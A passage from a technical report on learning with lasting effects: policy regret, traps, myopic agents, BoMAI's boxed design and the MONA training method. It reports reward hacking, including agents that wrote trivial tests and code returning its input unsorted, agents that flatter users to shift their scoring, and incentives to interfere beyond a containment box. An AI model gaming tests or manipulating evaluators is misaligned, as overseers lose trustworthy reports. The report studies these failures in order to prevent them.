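The second term, divided by $T$, is the block bound from the previous section with $\tau$ in place of $H$. An optimiser that knows its environment needs only more computation to lengthen its blocks, but a learner that lengthens its batches has fewer of them to learn from. If $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt{J}$, the first term grows as $\sqrt{T\tau}$ and the second shrinks as $T/\tau$. They balance when $\tau$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, and the policy regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$. For EXP3 with two actions and $m=5$, the bound is about 0.11 per step after a million steps and 0.011 after a billion.

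The learner doesn't have to know $m$, because batches of order $T^{1/3}$ are longer than any fixed $m$ once $T$ is large enough. If it does know $m$, it can leave the first $m-1$ rewards of each batch out of the average, so earlier batches don't distort what it learns. Arora and colleagues liken bounded memory to Ryabko and Hutter's earlier condition that the environment allows rapid recovery from mistakes.

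### What the learner gets to see

In 2012 nobody knew whether a better method than batching could reduce policy regret to $\sqrt{T}$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that none can under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. Their construction has two actions, and the learner loses 1 unit of reward each time it switches between them, so $m=2$. The two rewards follow the same random walk, except that one action's reward is always higher by $T^{-1/3}$.

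A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, so it has to switch to find out which action is better. With a horizon $T$ of a million steps, the two actions differ by 0.01 per step. This is far smaller than the random movement from one step to the next, so detecting it takes on the order of $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000, comparisons. A learner that makes them loses about that much to switching costs. If it makes far fewer, it never finds out which action is better and loses 0.01 on a sizeable share of the million steps, which is also on the order of 10,000.

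Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the regret is at least $T^{2/3}/40$. Because the constant is small, this exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ only after about four billion steps, so the result is more informative about very long runs than about a typical experiment. Their random walk also drifts outside any fixed range, while most theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) use a different walk that stays in range with high probability. Each value is the value at some earlier step plus noise. That step is sometimes the one just before and sometimes one much further back, chosen so that over a million steps no value is the sum of more than 20 noise terms. They cut off the rare values that leave the range and still prove a $T^{2/3}$ lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. Batching therefore achieves close to the best possible rate for bandit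 feedback and bounded memory.

The slow rate depends on rewards that drift together over time. If each action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues keeps regret very close to $\sqrt{T}$ even with switching costs, and its number of switches grows only as $\log\log T$.

When the only lasting effect of an action is a switching cost, the learner can recover the $\sqrt{T}$ rate if it also sees, after each step, what the other actions would have earned at that step. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on the two previous actions and not on the present one, so $m=3$. All present actions then earn the same, so seeing the other rewards adds no information, and the rate goes back to $T^{2/3}$. The learner would need to see what it would be earning now if it had acted differently earlier.

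### Gradual decisions and fading effects

Anava, Hazan and Mannor, in *Online Learning for Adversaries with Memory*, give the learner that information. After each step, it sees the loss that any sequence of recent decisions would have produced. They also assume that decisions vary continuously, like the share of a portfolio held in each asset, and that repeating a decision halfway between two others never produces a larger loss than the average from repeating each of the two.

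Batches are then unnecessary, because the learner can adjust its decision slightly at every step. If each adjustment is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the decision from $j$ steps ago differs from the present one by at most $j$ such adjustments. The learner's actual loss is therefore close to the loss it would have incurred by always making the present decision. For a fixed $m$, the differences between these losses sum to order $\sqrt{T}$ over the whole run, and the policy regret is also of order $\sqrt{T}$.

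In control engineering, effects usually fade gradually instead of ending after $m$ steps. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) studies systems whose next state is a linear function of the present state and the control input, plus a disturbance. The disturbances, such as gusts of wind, can follow any pattern as long as their size stays within a fixed limit.

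The method starts with a controller that keeps the system stable. Under this controller, the influence of an old input shrinks by at least a fixed proportion $\gamma$ at every step, up to a constant factor. The method therefore plans as if the system had started from rest $H$ steps ago. Over a run of $T$ steps, a horizon $H$ of order $\log(T)/\gamma$ is enough. With $\gamma=0.1$ and a million steps, this is about 138 steps, ignoring constants, after which an input has less than a millionth of its original influence. The regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ compared with the best linear controller that keeps the system stable to the same degree.

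Here the effects fade because of the controller as well as the environment. When someone balances a broom on one hand, small errors tend to grow, but quick corrections make them die away. Engineers can therefore make effects short-lived in systems where they couldn't have assumed this, but they need to understand the system first. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the learner knows the equations of motion and has a stabilising controller from the start, so it only has to learn how to handle the disturbances and the changing costs.

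How fast must effects fade for a learner to do well? Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, answer this for problems in which past decisions combine linearly. Let $\lVert A^k\rVert$ be the largest influence that a decision can still have after $k$ steps. Their basic result depends on what they call the effective memory capacity:

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}k\,\lVert A^k\rVert$$

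With other constants fixed, policy regret is at most of the order of the square root of $T$ times this sum. They also prove a matching lower bound for a variant of the sum, which shows that no better bound is possible for some problems. The factor $k$ appears because a learner that moves gradually may have moved $k$ times since a past decision, so older decisions differ more from the present one.

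The sum is 90 if influence shrinks by a tenth at every step and 9,900 if it shrinks by a hundredth, which makes the bound on regret about ten times higher. If influence falls only as $1/k$, every term equals 1, the sum is infinite, and the theorem gives no bound. The whole-plan bound in the previous section, which applies to an optimiser that knows its environment, still goes to zero when influence falls as $1/k$. The guarantee for learners therefore requires effects to fade faster than the guarantee for planners does. It also assumes that the learner knows how past decisions combine, and Kumar and colleagues leave the case where the learner doesn't know this to future work.

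### The choice of rival

Apart from the control result, these bounds compare the learner with the best single action or decision, which can be a very weak benchmark. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, give an example with two actions and $m=2$, in which an action earns 0 if the learner also took it on the previous step and 1 otherwise. Alternating between the actions earns 1 at every step. A learner that always repeats one action earns only 1 in total but has zero policy regret, because always repeating the other action would earn no more.

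One could instead compare the learner with the best sequence of actions chosen in hindsight. Malik and colleagues call the gap in reward complete policy regret. Even at $m=1$, a learner may be unable to come close to this benchmark. Suppose a coin toss decides at each step which of two actions earns 1 and which earns 0. The best sequence in hindsight earns 1 at every step, while no learner can earn more than 0.5 per step on average.

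The coin example works because the rewards keep changing unpredictably. Malik and colleagues therefore also consider environments in which the same recent actions always earn the same reward. The learner can still fail. One example is a combination lock with two buttons that gives a reward of 1 only when the learner presses the first button right after entering a secret sequence of $m-1$ presses. A rival that knows the sequence earns this reward at least once every $m$ steps. The learner has to search for the sequence, which takes on the order of $2^m$ steps. There are about a billion possible sequences of 30 presses.

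By the block bound, an optimiser that knew the combination could plan in blocks much longer than 31 steps and lose little. Short-lived effects can therefore make planning easy while learning remains infeasible, unless the learner is compared with a weaker rival or knows more about the environment.

Malik and colleagues choose the second course. In their tallying bandit, an action's average reward depends only on its tally, the number of times the learner took it in the last $m$ steps. They have in mind recommender systems, whose users may tire of a type of video they have seen too often. With $k$ actions, the learner has only $mk$ average rewards to learn, instead of one for each possible sequence of actions. If rewards contain no noise, it can try every action at every tally and then plan the best schedule, which keeps its complete policy regret to at most $(m+1)k$.

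With noisy rewards, their method considers schedules that repeat every $\sqrt{T}$ steps, estimates each one's reward, and discards the poor ones. Its complete policy regret is of order $mk\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is better than the $T^{2/3}$ of batching, even though the rival is stronger, because the environment follows a fixed rule. However, the method needs to know $m$ and requires an impractical amount of computation, and the constant in its bound is so large that with two actions and $m=2$ the bound is uninformative until well past 23 million steps.

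Arora and colleagues offer an intermediate class, the sequences that change action at most $s$ times. They get a rate of $T^{2/3}$ for any fixed $s$, up to a logarithmic factor. This result doesn't help in the alternating example, where the best sequence changes action at every step.

| Rival | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|
| Best single action, standard regret | How other past actions would have changed the rewards |
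| Best single action, policy regret | Gains from varying the action |
| Best sequence with at most $s$ changes, policy regret | Schedules that keep changing |
| Best stabilising linear controller | Controllers of any other kind |
| Best sequence of actions, policy regret | Nothing, but low regret requires a predictable and simple environment |

All of these measures add up rewards over the whole run, so they also don't show where the losses fall. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that a system could be badly wrong on every important question and still predict as well as any human in total, if it did much better than humans on some trivial detail. He suggests adding rivals built from the system itself to the comparison, such as a human who can consult it but relies on ordinary judgement when the stakes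 are high. A system that did well on trivial details but badly on important questions would do worse than that team. Christiano finds this solution unsatisfying.

### Scores that respond to the answer

Christiano also distinguishes two guarantees for an agent whose answers may influence the person who scores them. In each round the agent receives an input $x$ and gives an answer $y$. It then learns a scoring function $f$, which assigns every possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and receives the score $f(x,y)$. Reading $y$ may change how the user scores.

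Under the first guarantee, the agent does almost as well as the best algorithm in the comparison class on any fixed sequence of inputs and scoring functions. Such an agent predicts the scoring function $f$ and picks the answer that scores best under it. The second guarantee fixes only how the scoring function depends on the answer. The agent predicts the $f$ that would follow each possible answer, and picks the answer that scores best under the $f$ predicted for that answer.

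For example, suppose a user who has read an honest answer would rate it 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a user who has read the flattering answer would rate it 0.9 and the honest one 0.5 (the numbers are this report's own). Under the first guarantee, an agent that is always honest has no regret, and neither does one that always flatters, because each produces users who prefer the kind of answer it gives. The second guarantee rules out honesty, because flattery ends up rated 0.9 and honesty 0.8.

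Only the second guarantee accounts for an answer's effect on later scoring. Christiano considers the first more useful for keeping AI systems under control, and the example suggests this is because an agent gains nothing under it by changing the user's standards. But the first guarantee doesn't prevent the agent from changing them, and an agent that happens to start out flattering the user has no reason to stop.

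He adds that guarantees of the first kind are typically easier to obtain, which his account of regret elsewhere in the essay helps to explain. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals when a learner can work out how every rival would have done, but generally grows in proportion to their number when it has to try each one. For a million rivals, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20. An agent that treats $f$ as fixed can score all possible answers after every round, but one that has to allow for its own influence sees only the $f$ that followed the answer it gave, so it has to experiment, as with arm B.

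Even the second guarantee covers less than policy regret, because it links each round's answer only to the scoring in that round. If one flattering answer makes the user less critical for a year, neither guarantee counts the higher scores in later rounds. Policy regret counts them, but no learner can keep policy regret low in every environment unless there is some limit on how long such effects last.

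## The case against assuming short-lived effects

People who reject the short-lived prior don't dispute the bounds that follow from it. They object that nobody is entitled to the prior, because a lasting effect can stay hidden until it is too late to act on it. They add that any prior broad enough to reflect our ignorance of the world includes traps, and that a slightly longer horizon is not a dependable remedy. (The small calculations in this section are the report's own unless the text names a source for them.)

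### Evidence that comes too late

Suppose the owner who bought cheap oil thinks it will either break the machine on day 100 or do no harm at all. Let $\mu$ be the harmless environment, $\nu$ the one with the breakdown, and $h_N$ the history of the first $N$ days. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\nu\mid h_N)}{P(\mu\mid h_N)}=\frac{w(\nu)}{w(\mu)}\cdot\frac{P(h_N\mid\nu)}{P(h_N\mid\mu)}$$

In both environments, the machine runs for the first 99 days, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds stay equal to the prior odds. An owner who initially gave the breakdown a 1% probability still gives it 1% on the evening of day 99.

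Good days are evidence against harm that would already have caused a breakdown. Suppose the owner thinks the oil is as likely to be harmful as not, and that if it is harmful, the delay before the breakdown exceeds $n$ days with probability $n^{-1/2}$. After 10,000 good days, the probability that the oil is harmful has fallen to about 1%. But if it is harmful, the chance of a breakdown in the next 10,000 days is 29%, the same as the chance, after 100 good days, of a breakdown in the next 100. Data can therefore make a lasting effect unlikely, but how quickly depends on the prior, and they provide no evidence against delays longer than the record.

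*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a harder case, in which the learner's own behaviour prevents it from ever telling two environments apart. In the first, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A learner that never randomises and eventually does well here must at some point stop making long runs of "down". The second environment is identical up to that point. After it, a long enough run of "down" (about 29 steps at a discount factor of 0.99) makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The learner never makes such a run, so it sees the same history in both environments, however much data it collects. In the second, the discounted average of its future rewards is at most 0.5, when it could have been at least 0.75.

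### The floor under the averaged bound

The bound that averages over memory lengths, derived earlier, never falls below the probability $p$ that effects are permanent. Suppose that with probability 0.01 an action can cause a permanent loss of 1 per step, and that otherwise effects last five steps. The bound is then

$$0.01+\frac{3.96}{H}$$

which is 0.109 at $H=40$, 0.020 at $H=400$ and 0.011 at $H=4{,}000$. Beyond a few hundred steps, a longer horizon improves the bound very little.

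The actual loss can be smaller than the lowest value the bound can take. If the optimiser has an accurate model of its environment and the permanent loss begins 50 steps after the action, an optimiser with a horizon of several hundred steps predicts the loss and avoids it. The actual loss stays near $p$ only when the harm takes longer than the horizon to appear, or when the optimiser has to act before it can find out which action is harmful. If half of the permanent losses take more than 10,000 steps to appear, a horizon of 10,000 still allows an expected loss of up to 0.005 per step. Defending long but finite horizons therefore requires a prior over delays as well as over permanence, and early data provide little evidence about the longest delays.

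The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. An expected loss of 0.01 per step over a million steps comes to 10,000. Here, that total combines a 99% chance of losing almost nothing with a 1% chance of losing almost everything. A small average won't reassure someone who cares mainly about avoiding the second outcome.

### Keeping the stakes low

One reply is to use the optimiser only where a permanent loss of this size can't happen. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

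His formal version uses $U_t(y)$, the expected total value if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned system, one that does what people want, makes every later decision. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference in $U_t$ between two outputs, and $k$ the number of steps before new data can influence the system's decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss relative to an aligned system to the order of

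$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

With $\rho=1$ and $k=10$, this is 0.01 per step over a million steps and 0.001 over a hundred million, ignoring constants. Christiano argues that the total loss is the sum of the loss each decision adds when good decisions follow it. If the training signal measures those losses correctly, keeping the sum small is an ordinary online learning problem. His proof covers only convex losses. Neural network losses aren't convex, but he expects something similar to hold for them.

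Low stakes and short-lived effects are different conditions. An action can have a permanent effect and still be low-stakes if the total loss is small. For example, if the owner can replace a broken machine in three days, a breakdown costs about three days' earnings. But a permanent loss of 1 per step can make $\rho$ as large as $T$, and the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss. Requiring $\rho$ to be small therefore excludes traps from the guarantee without making an agent any better at handling them.

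Low stakes don't justify training on near-term reward. Suppose an action earns an extra 0.1 now but reduces later reward by 0.3 in total over the next thousand steps. The stakes are low, since each use loses only 0.2 overall. A system trained on $U_t$, which includes the later losses, soon stops taking the action. A system trained on immediate reward keeps taking it at every step, because retraining rewards the same choice again. Christiano warns that even if every big change is slow, AI could still do great harm in "a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. He also accepts that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that stay unknown for years.

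### Traps in broad priors

Someone who can't restrict the setting might instead try to cover every possibility. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, with more weight on those that a shorter program can describe. This prior includes environments that aren't ergodic. For example, a program that gives a reward of 0.5 until the agent presses a certain button, and 0 ever after, is very short, so a universal prior must give it some weight.

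A universal prior also gives surprising weight to long delays, because "fail at step one billion" takes hardly more code than "fail at step seven". As the horizon grows, the weight on traps that open beyond it goes to zero, but more slowly than any computable rate. The prior therefore offers very little support for a guarantee based on any practical horizon.

Some kinds of optimality do not require ergodicity. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) note in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It is also self-optimising in any collection of environments where this is possible. But it isn't guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, because it may stop exploring.

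Their own agent works with a finite collection of environments. It picks the environment where it could get the most reward, follows the best policy for it, and discards it if an observation contradicts it. If no observation ever does, the agent gets the reward it expected, which is at least as much as it could get in the true environment from that point. In the deterministic case, each contradiction removes one environment, so the number of mistakes is limited. With ten environments and a discount factor of 0.99, their bound implies that the agent falls short of the optimum by more than 1% of the maximum value on at most about 4,600 steps.

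The words "from that point" matter because an agent can count as optimal even after ruining its own prospects. Suppose a blue lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time, while a single pull of a red lever fixes the reward at either 1 or 0 forever. The optimistic agent pulls the red lever even if the chance of getting 1 is one in a million. If it gets 0 forever, no policy could do better from then on, so it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge the same flaw in their definitions, under which an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal. A long-horizon Bayesian pulls the red lever only if it thinks 1 is more likely than 0. This is far more sensible, but the decision depends entirely on the prior.

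Lattimore and Hutter distinguish strong asymptotic optimality, in which the agent's future value approaches the best available from its current position, from a weak version that requires this only on average over time. They prove that, with a computable discount function, no deterministic policy achieves the strong version in all deterministic computable environments. The weak version is possible under geometric discounting, the kind used in this report, but not under a schedule that makes the agent's effective horizon grow in proportion to its age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the weak version is possible in all computable environments, including those with chance events, if the effective horizon grows slowly enough. These guarantees depend on the agent being somewhat short-sighted, because an agent that keeps looking further ahead as it ages needs ever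 longer experiments to discover better options.

### Agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. They prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Almost the same result holds even for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or permanently loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally also destroy itself.

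The proof uses the idea behind the "up" and "down" example. If the agent tried some course of action only finitely often, it would do badly in a computable environment where one more try leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment must therefore try everything infinitely often. If it can always attempt something with at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its probability of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.00004. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

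Cohen and colleagues argue that algorithms that assume Gaussian noise often fail only marginally when the real noise is different, whereas algorithms that assume ergodicity may fail catastrophically, because the assumption rules out catastrophe. They consider it reasonable, by comparison, that AIXI gives up on exploration. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards, or else gives 0 forever. With even odds that the second action never gives a reward and a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying even though the action might start to give a reward at the next step.

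In defence of short horizons, long-horizon learners also fall into traps, and they have more reason to run risky experiments because they have longer to benefit from what they discover. A short-horizon optimiser ignores traps that offer only a distant reward, but it is most exposed to those that offer an immediate one, like the cheap oil. Whether a short horizon makes an agent safer from traps therefore depends on which kind is more common, which is again an assumption built into the prior.

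The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy lists traps among the open problems in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*. Once a prior includes them, computing the best Bayesian policy becomes intractable, even for a few deterministic environments with few states. It also becomes unclear what counts as successful learning or how to measure its speed. A reader commenting on her essay points out that people nevertheless cope with traps. A theory that predicts a dangerous effect often predicts a harmless one too, so we can test the theory on the harmless one. For example, someone who suspects that cheap oil will damage an engine could first try it in a small, expendable one. This is a good answer to the argument that early data can't settle the matter, as long as the danger follows a regular pattern that can be observed elsewhere. It doesn't help with a trap that resembles nothing the agent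 can safely test.

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to defer. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it also outperformed both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and people have to trust the mentor not to cause the disasters they fear, but it doesn't require assuming that effects are short-lived.

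### Building the boundaries

If nobody can verify that the world divides into episodes, a designer can try to create that division. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called BoMAI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises reward only within the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent can't affect the outside world until then, when it has already received all of the episode's rewards. Its answers may have effects that last for centuries, but those effects can't increase the reward it maximises.

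For this to work, the agent must also believe that it has nothing to gain from interfering with the outside world. The problem of indistinguishable environments applies here too. One model of the world might predict that the reward is whatever the operator enters in the room, and another that it is whatever a record outside the room shows a week later. If the two have always matched, past data do not favour the first model, but an agent that plans with the second has a reason to interfere.

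Cohen and colleagues deal with this by using a prior that penalises models that need more memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the real world. As the penalty increases, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. In support, though only as a proof of concept, they report that memory use rose with the size of the environment among above-median agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks. The design thus replaces an assumption about how long effects last with one about how much memory different models need.

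The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the paper gives only informal arguments for the period before that. It also calls the algorithm "wildly intractable". Even if the algorithm worked perfectly, it would do little for long-term performance. The operator judges answers inside the room, so a bridge design that looks convincing earns full reward even if the bridge collapses twenty years later. The operator's memories also carry over from one episode to the next, so the world does not reset. The box supports the safety guarantee described in the opening section by removing the incentive to arrange distant outcomes, but it does not solve the problems caused by ignoring those outcomes.

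### More foresight and less reward

Opponents of the short-lived prior can't simply recommend a somewhat longer horizon, because extra foresight doesn't help steadily. In the example by Farquhar and colleagues from the opening section, the agent's only real choice comes in the first state, and everything after it follows automatically. With the illustrative rewards given there, the optimiser compares these sums:

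| Steps counted | Upper path | Lower path | Choice | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

Optimising over all three steps guarantees the best total, but extending the horizon from one step to two gives the worst possible total. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that general claims about the benefits of foresight need strong assumptions about the environments an agent might meet.

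One such assumption is that a choice affects rewards for at most $m$ steps, which is the short-lived prior applied to a single decision. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference in reward between the two paths at step $t$, and let $D(H)=\delta_1+\dots+\delta_H$. An $H$-step optimiser chooses by the sign of $D(H)$, while the right choice depends on the sign of $D(T)$. Under this assumption, $D(H)$ stops changing at $H=m$, so every horizon from $m$ upwards gives the right answer.

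Suppose instead that the choice can matter forever, and that each $\delta_t$ is an independent draw from the same bell curve centred on zero, so early differences carry no information about later ones. Each extra step of foresight then helps on average, and the expected gain over choosing at random grows in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$. But a short horizon can still miss most of the possible gain. A horizon covering 1% of the period captures only 10% of the gain and picks the better path 53% of the time. One covering a quarter of the period captures half of the gain and picks the better path two-thirds of the time.

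Farquhar and colleagues note that the same irregularity prevents a simple proof that myopic training rules out long reward hacks. An agent with a short horizon might take the first steps of a hack because they happen to earn high short-term reward, and then be close enough to find the remaining steps. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning and very unlikely in the real world, where they think such hacks are hard to find. That judgement also depends on which environments the agent will encounter.

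## Feedback that includes an evaluator's forecast

A one-step optimiser can serve the long term if someone puts the long term into its reward. This requires no assumption about how quickly effects fade, but it does require a forecast of what each action will be worth later, and the guarantee can only be as good as the forecast. (The error bounds and the calculations about machines and shares in this section are the report's own.)

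### Moving the planning into the reward

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can earn starting from state $s$. A function that gives such a number for every state is a value function. If $s'$ is the state that follows, then

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

The expectation on the right is the value of action $a$, written $Q^*(s,a)$. Any action that maximises it is optimal over the whole future. An optimiser that receives $r(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')$ as its reward can therefore act optimally by maximising only its expected immediate reward, because whoever computed $V^*$ has already done the planning. Farquhar and colleagues prove the same result for their own method.

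In the machine example from the opening section, with a discount factor of 0.9, the future under the best schedule is worth 8.40 on the morning after a service and 7.56 when the machine is neglected. Running the neglected machine scores 0.2 + 0.9 × 7.56 = 7.00, and servicing it scores 0 + 0.9 × 8.40 = 7.56. The one-step optimiser therefore now services the machine, where previously it kept running it without servicing it.

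A much cruder forecast would be enough. Suppose the owner adds a fixed bonus to any choice that leaves the machine able to earn 1 the next day. Any bonus between 0.2 and 1 produces the best schedule, which averages 0.8 a day, because it is large enough to get a neglected machine serviced but not so large that the optimiser services it too early.

Forecasts also work for effects that never fade. An evaluator has reason to rate the cheap oil poorly on day 1 only if they know it will break the machine. Relying on forecasts therefore turns uncertainty about the environment into uncertainty about what the evaluator knows.

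### How accurate the forecast must be

Suppose every score is within $e$ of the true action value. The action with the highest score may look better than it is by $e$, while the best action looks worse than it is by $e$, so a greedy choice gives up at most $2e$. The optimiser may repeat this mistake at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most

$$2e\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

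With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible total is 100, and an error of $e=0.01$ reduces the total by at most 2. The loss can be this large. If one action always earns 0.5 and another always earns 0.48, their values differ by 0.02. An evaluator who rates both at the midpoint of those values is wrong by 0.01 each time, but an optimiser that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 0.02 at every step, or 2 in total.

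This is a demanding standard because the scores run up to 100, so an error of 0.01 is one part in ten thousand of that range. If the evaluator is off by 1% of the range, $e$ is 1 and the bound is 200, which is twice the largest possible loss. The approach may still work in practice because only comparisons between actions matter. An evaluator who greatly underestimates future value, but by the same amount for every available action, causes no loss.

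A longer horizon also reduces the reliance on the forecast. Suppose the optimiser plans $H$ steps using the real rewards, adds a forecast of the value of the state it ends in, and carries out the whole plan before making another. If the forecast is within $e$ of the true value, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H e}{1-\gamma^H}$$

With $e=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 198 for one-step plans, 19 for ten-step plans and 1.2 for hundred-step plans. It falls because an optimiser with longer plans uses the forecast less often, and each forecast covers a more heavily discounted part of the future. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar intermediate method, in which the optimiser counts several steps of reward and then an approval score. They treat the number of steps as a trade-off between performance and safety, since each additional step gives the optimiser more room to arrange something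 that the evaluator didn't foresee.

### Prices as forecasts

Subtracting the value of the present state from every score changes no greedy choice, because it lowers the score of each available action by the same amount. The reward becomes

$$r(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

In this form, each step subtracts the value that the previous step added, so over a long run the added terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, which no policy can alter. This holds for any bounded function of the state, however wrong, so a full-horizon optimiser has the same best policy with or without the extra terms. Engineers use this technique, called potential-based reward shaping, to give learners early hints without changing the best policy. But a one-step optimiser never counts the later subtraction, so a wrong function misleads it.

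Investors receive shaped rewards every day. The day's profit on a share is the dividend plus the change in price, and if the price equals the expected discounted value of later dividends, the profit takes the form above. Christiano considers maximising wealth over 100 minutes almost useless as a substitute for maximising it over a year, but he makes an exception for fields like day trading, where valuing holdings at the market price acts as a strong value function.

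Suppose a firm skips some maintenance, which raises today's dividend by 0.5 and lowers the value of later dividends by 3. If share buyers notice, the share price falls by 3 and the owner is 2.5 poorer by the evening, so even an owner who cares only about today would object. If they don't notice, the owner is 0.5 richer. The price includes the buyers' forecast, so neither the owner nor the firm has to make one, but the owner's short-sightedness is harmless only for effects that buyers know about. Most work in progress has no market price, so someone has to make the forecast deliberately.

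### The MONA method

The name MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues designed it for training AI systems whose reward may be faulty in ways that nobody detects. At each step, training works like this:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. The environment gives an immediate reward $r^I$ for what the action achieves at once, which is often nothing.
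3. An evaluator, who may be a person or another model, gives an approval reward $r^A$ for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to favour actions with a high $r^I+r^A$, and lets no later reward affect how it treats this action.

Existing algorithms need little change. The trainer cuts each recorded run into single-step episodes, adds the approval reward to each, and updates the agent as usual.

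MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, in which the agent must take at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. In ordinary training, the reward for the last step also reinforces the steps that set it up. MONA reinforces a set-up step only if the evaluator approves of it on its own merits. The causal argument in the opening section implies that the agent has no incentive to control later states. But the agent still has an incentive to control its present approval, so it can gain by making a bad action look good.

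Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval for an action is the expected value of letting a certain expert take over immediately afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. An agent trained to imitate the expert could at best equal it. The proof is a standard one. The expert's own action is always available, and the agent departs from it only for one that scores at least as well, so following the agent for one step and then the expert is never worse than following the expert throughout. Applying the argument again at each later step extends the result to the whole future.

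The size of the improvement depends on the evaluator. Suppose the machine's evaluator never services machines and accurately forecasts the results of continuing that way, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent trained on this evaluator's approval does service the machine, because the evaluator can see that a serviced machine earns more even if it is never serviced again. The agent services it every second day and averages 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the evaluator and 0.8 for the best schedule. This is too often, because the evaluator assumes that nobody will service the machine later and so values each opportunity as if it were the final one.

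If the evaluator now forecasts assuming that the improved agent stays in charge, a second round of training finds the best schedule. Repeating these rounds is a standard way to solve the full-horizon problem. An evaluator who keeps updating the forecast to reflect the agent's behaviour can therefore recover all the performance of long-horizon optimisation, along with the plans that the short horizon was meant to exclude.

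Both performance theorems require exact approval and concern the reward that the designer specified. MONA is meant for situations where that reward is wrong. The theorems don't establish how well the agent does by the designer's real standards in those situations, so that has to be tested experimentally.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback so that only the optimisation horizon differed.

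In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code was scored on the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers told the model to program badly because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

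After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing the same trivial test ten times. One agent, asked to sort a list, tested only a list that was already sorted and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The ordinary agents earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on good-quality tests the researchers had held back.

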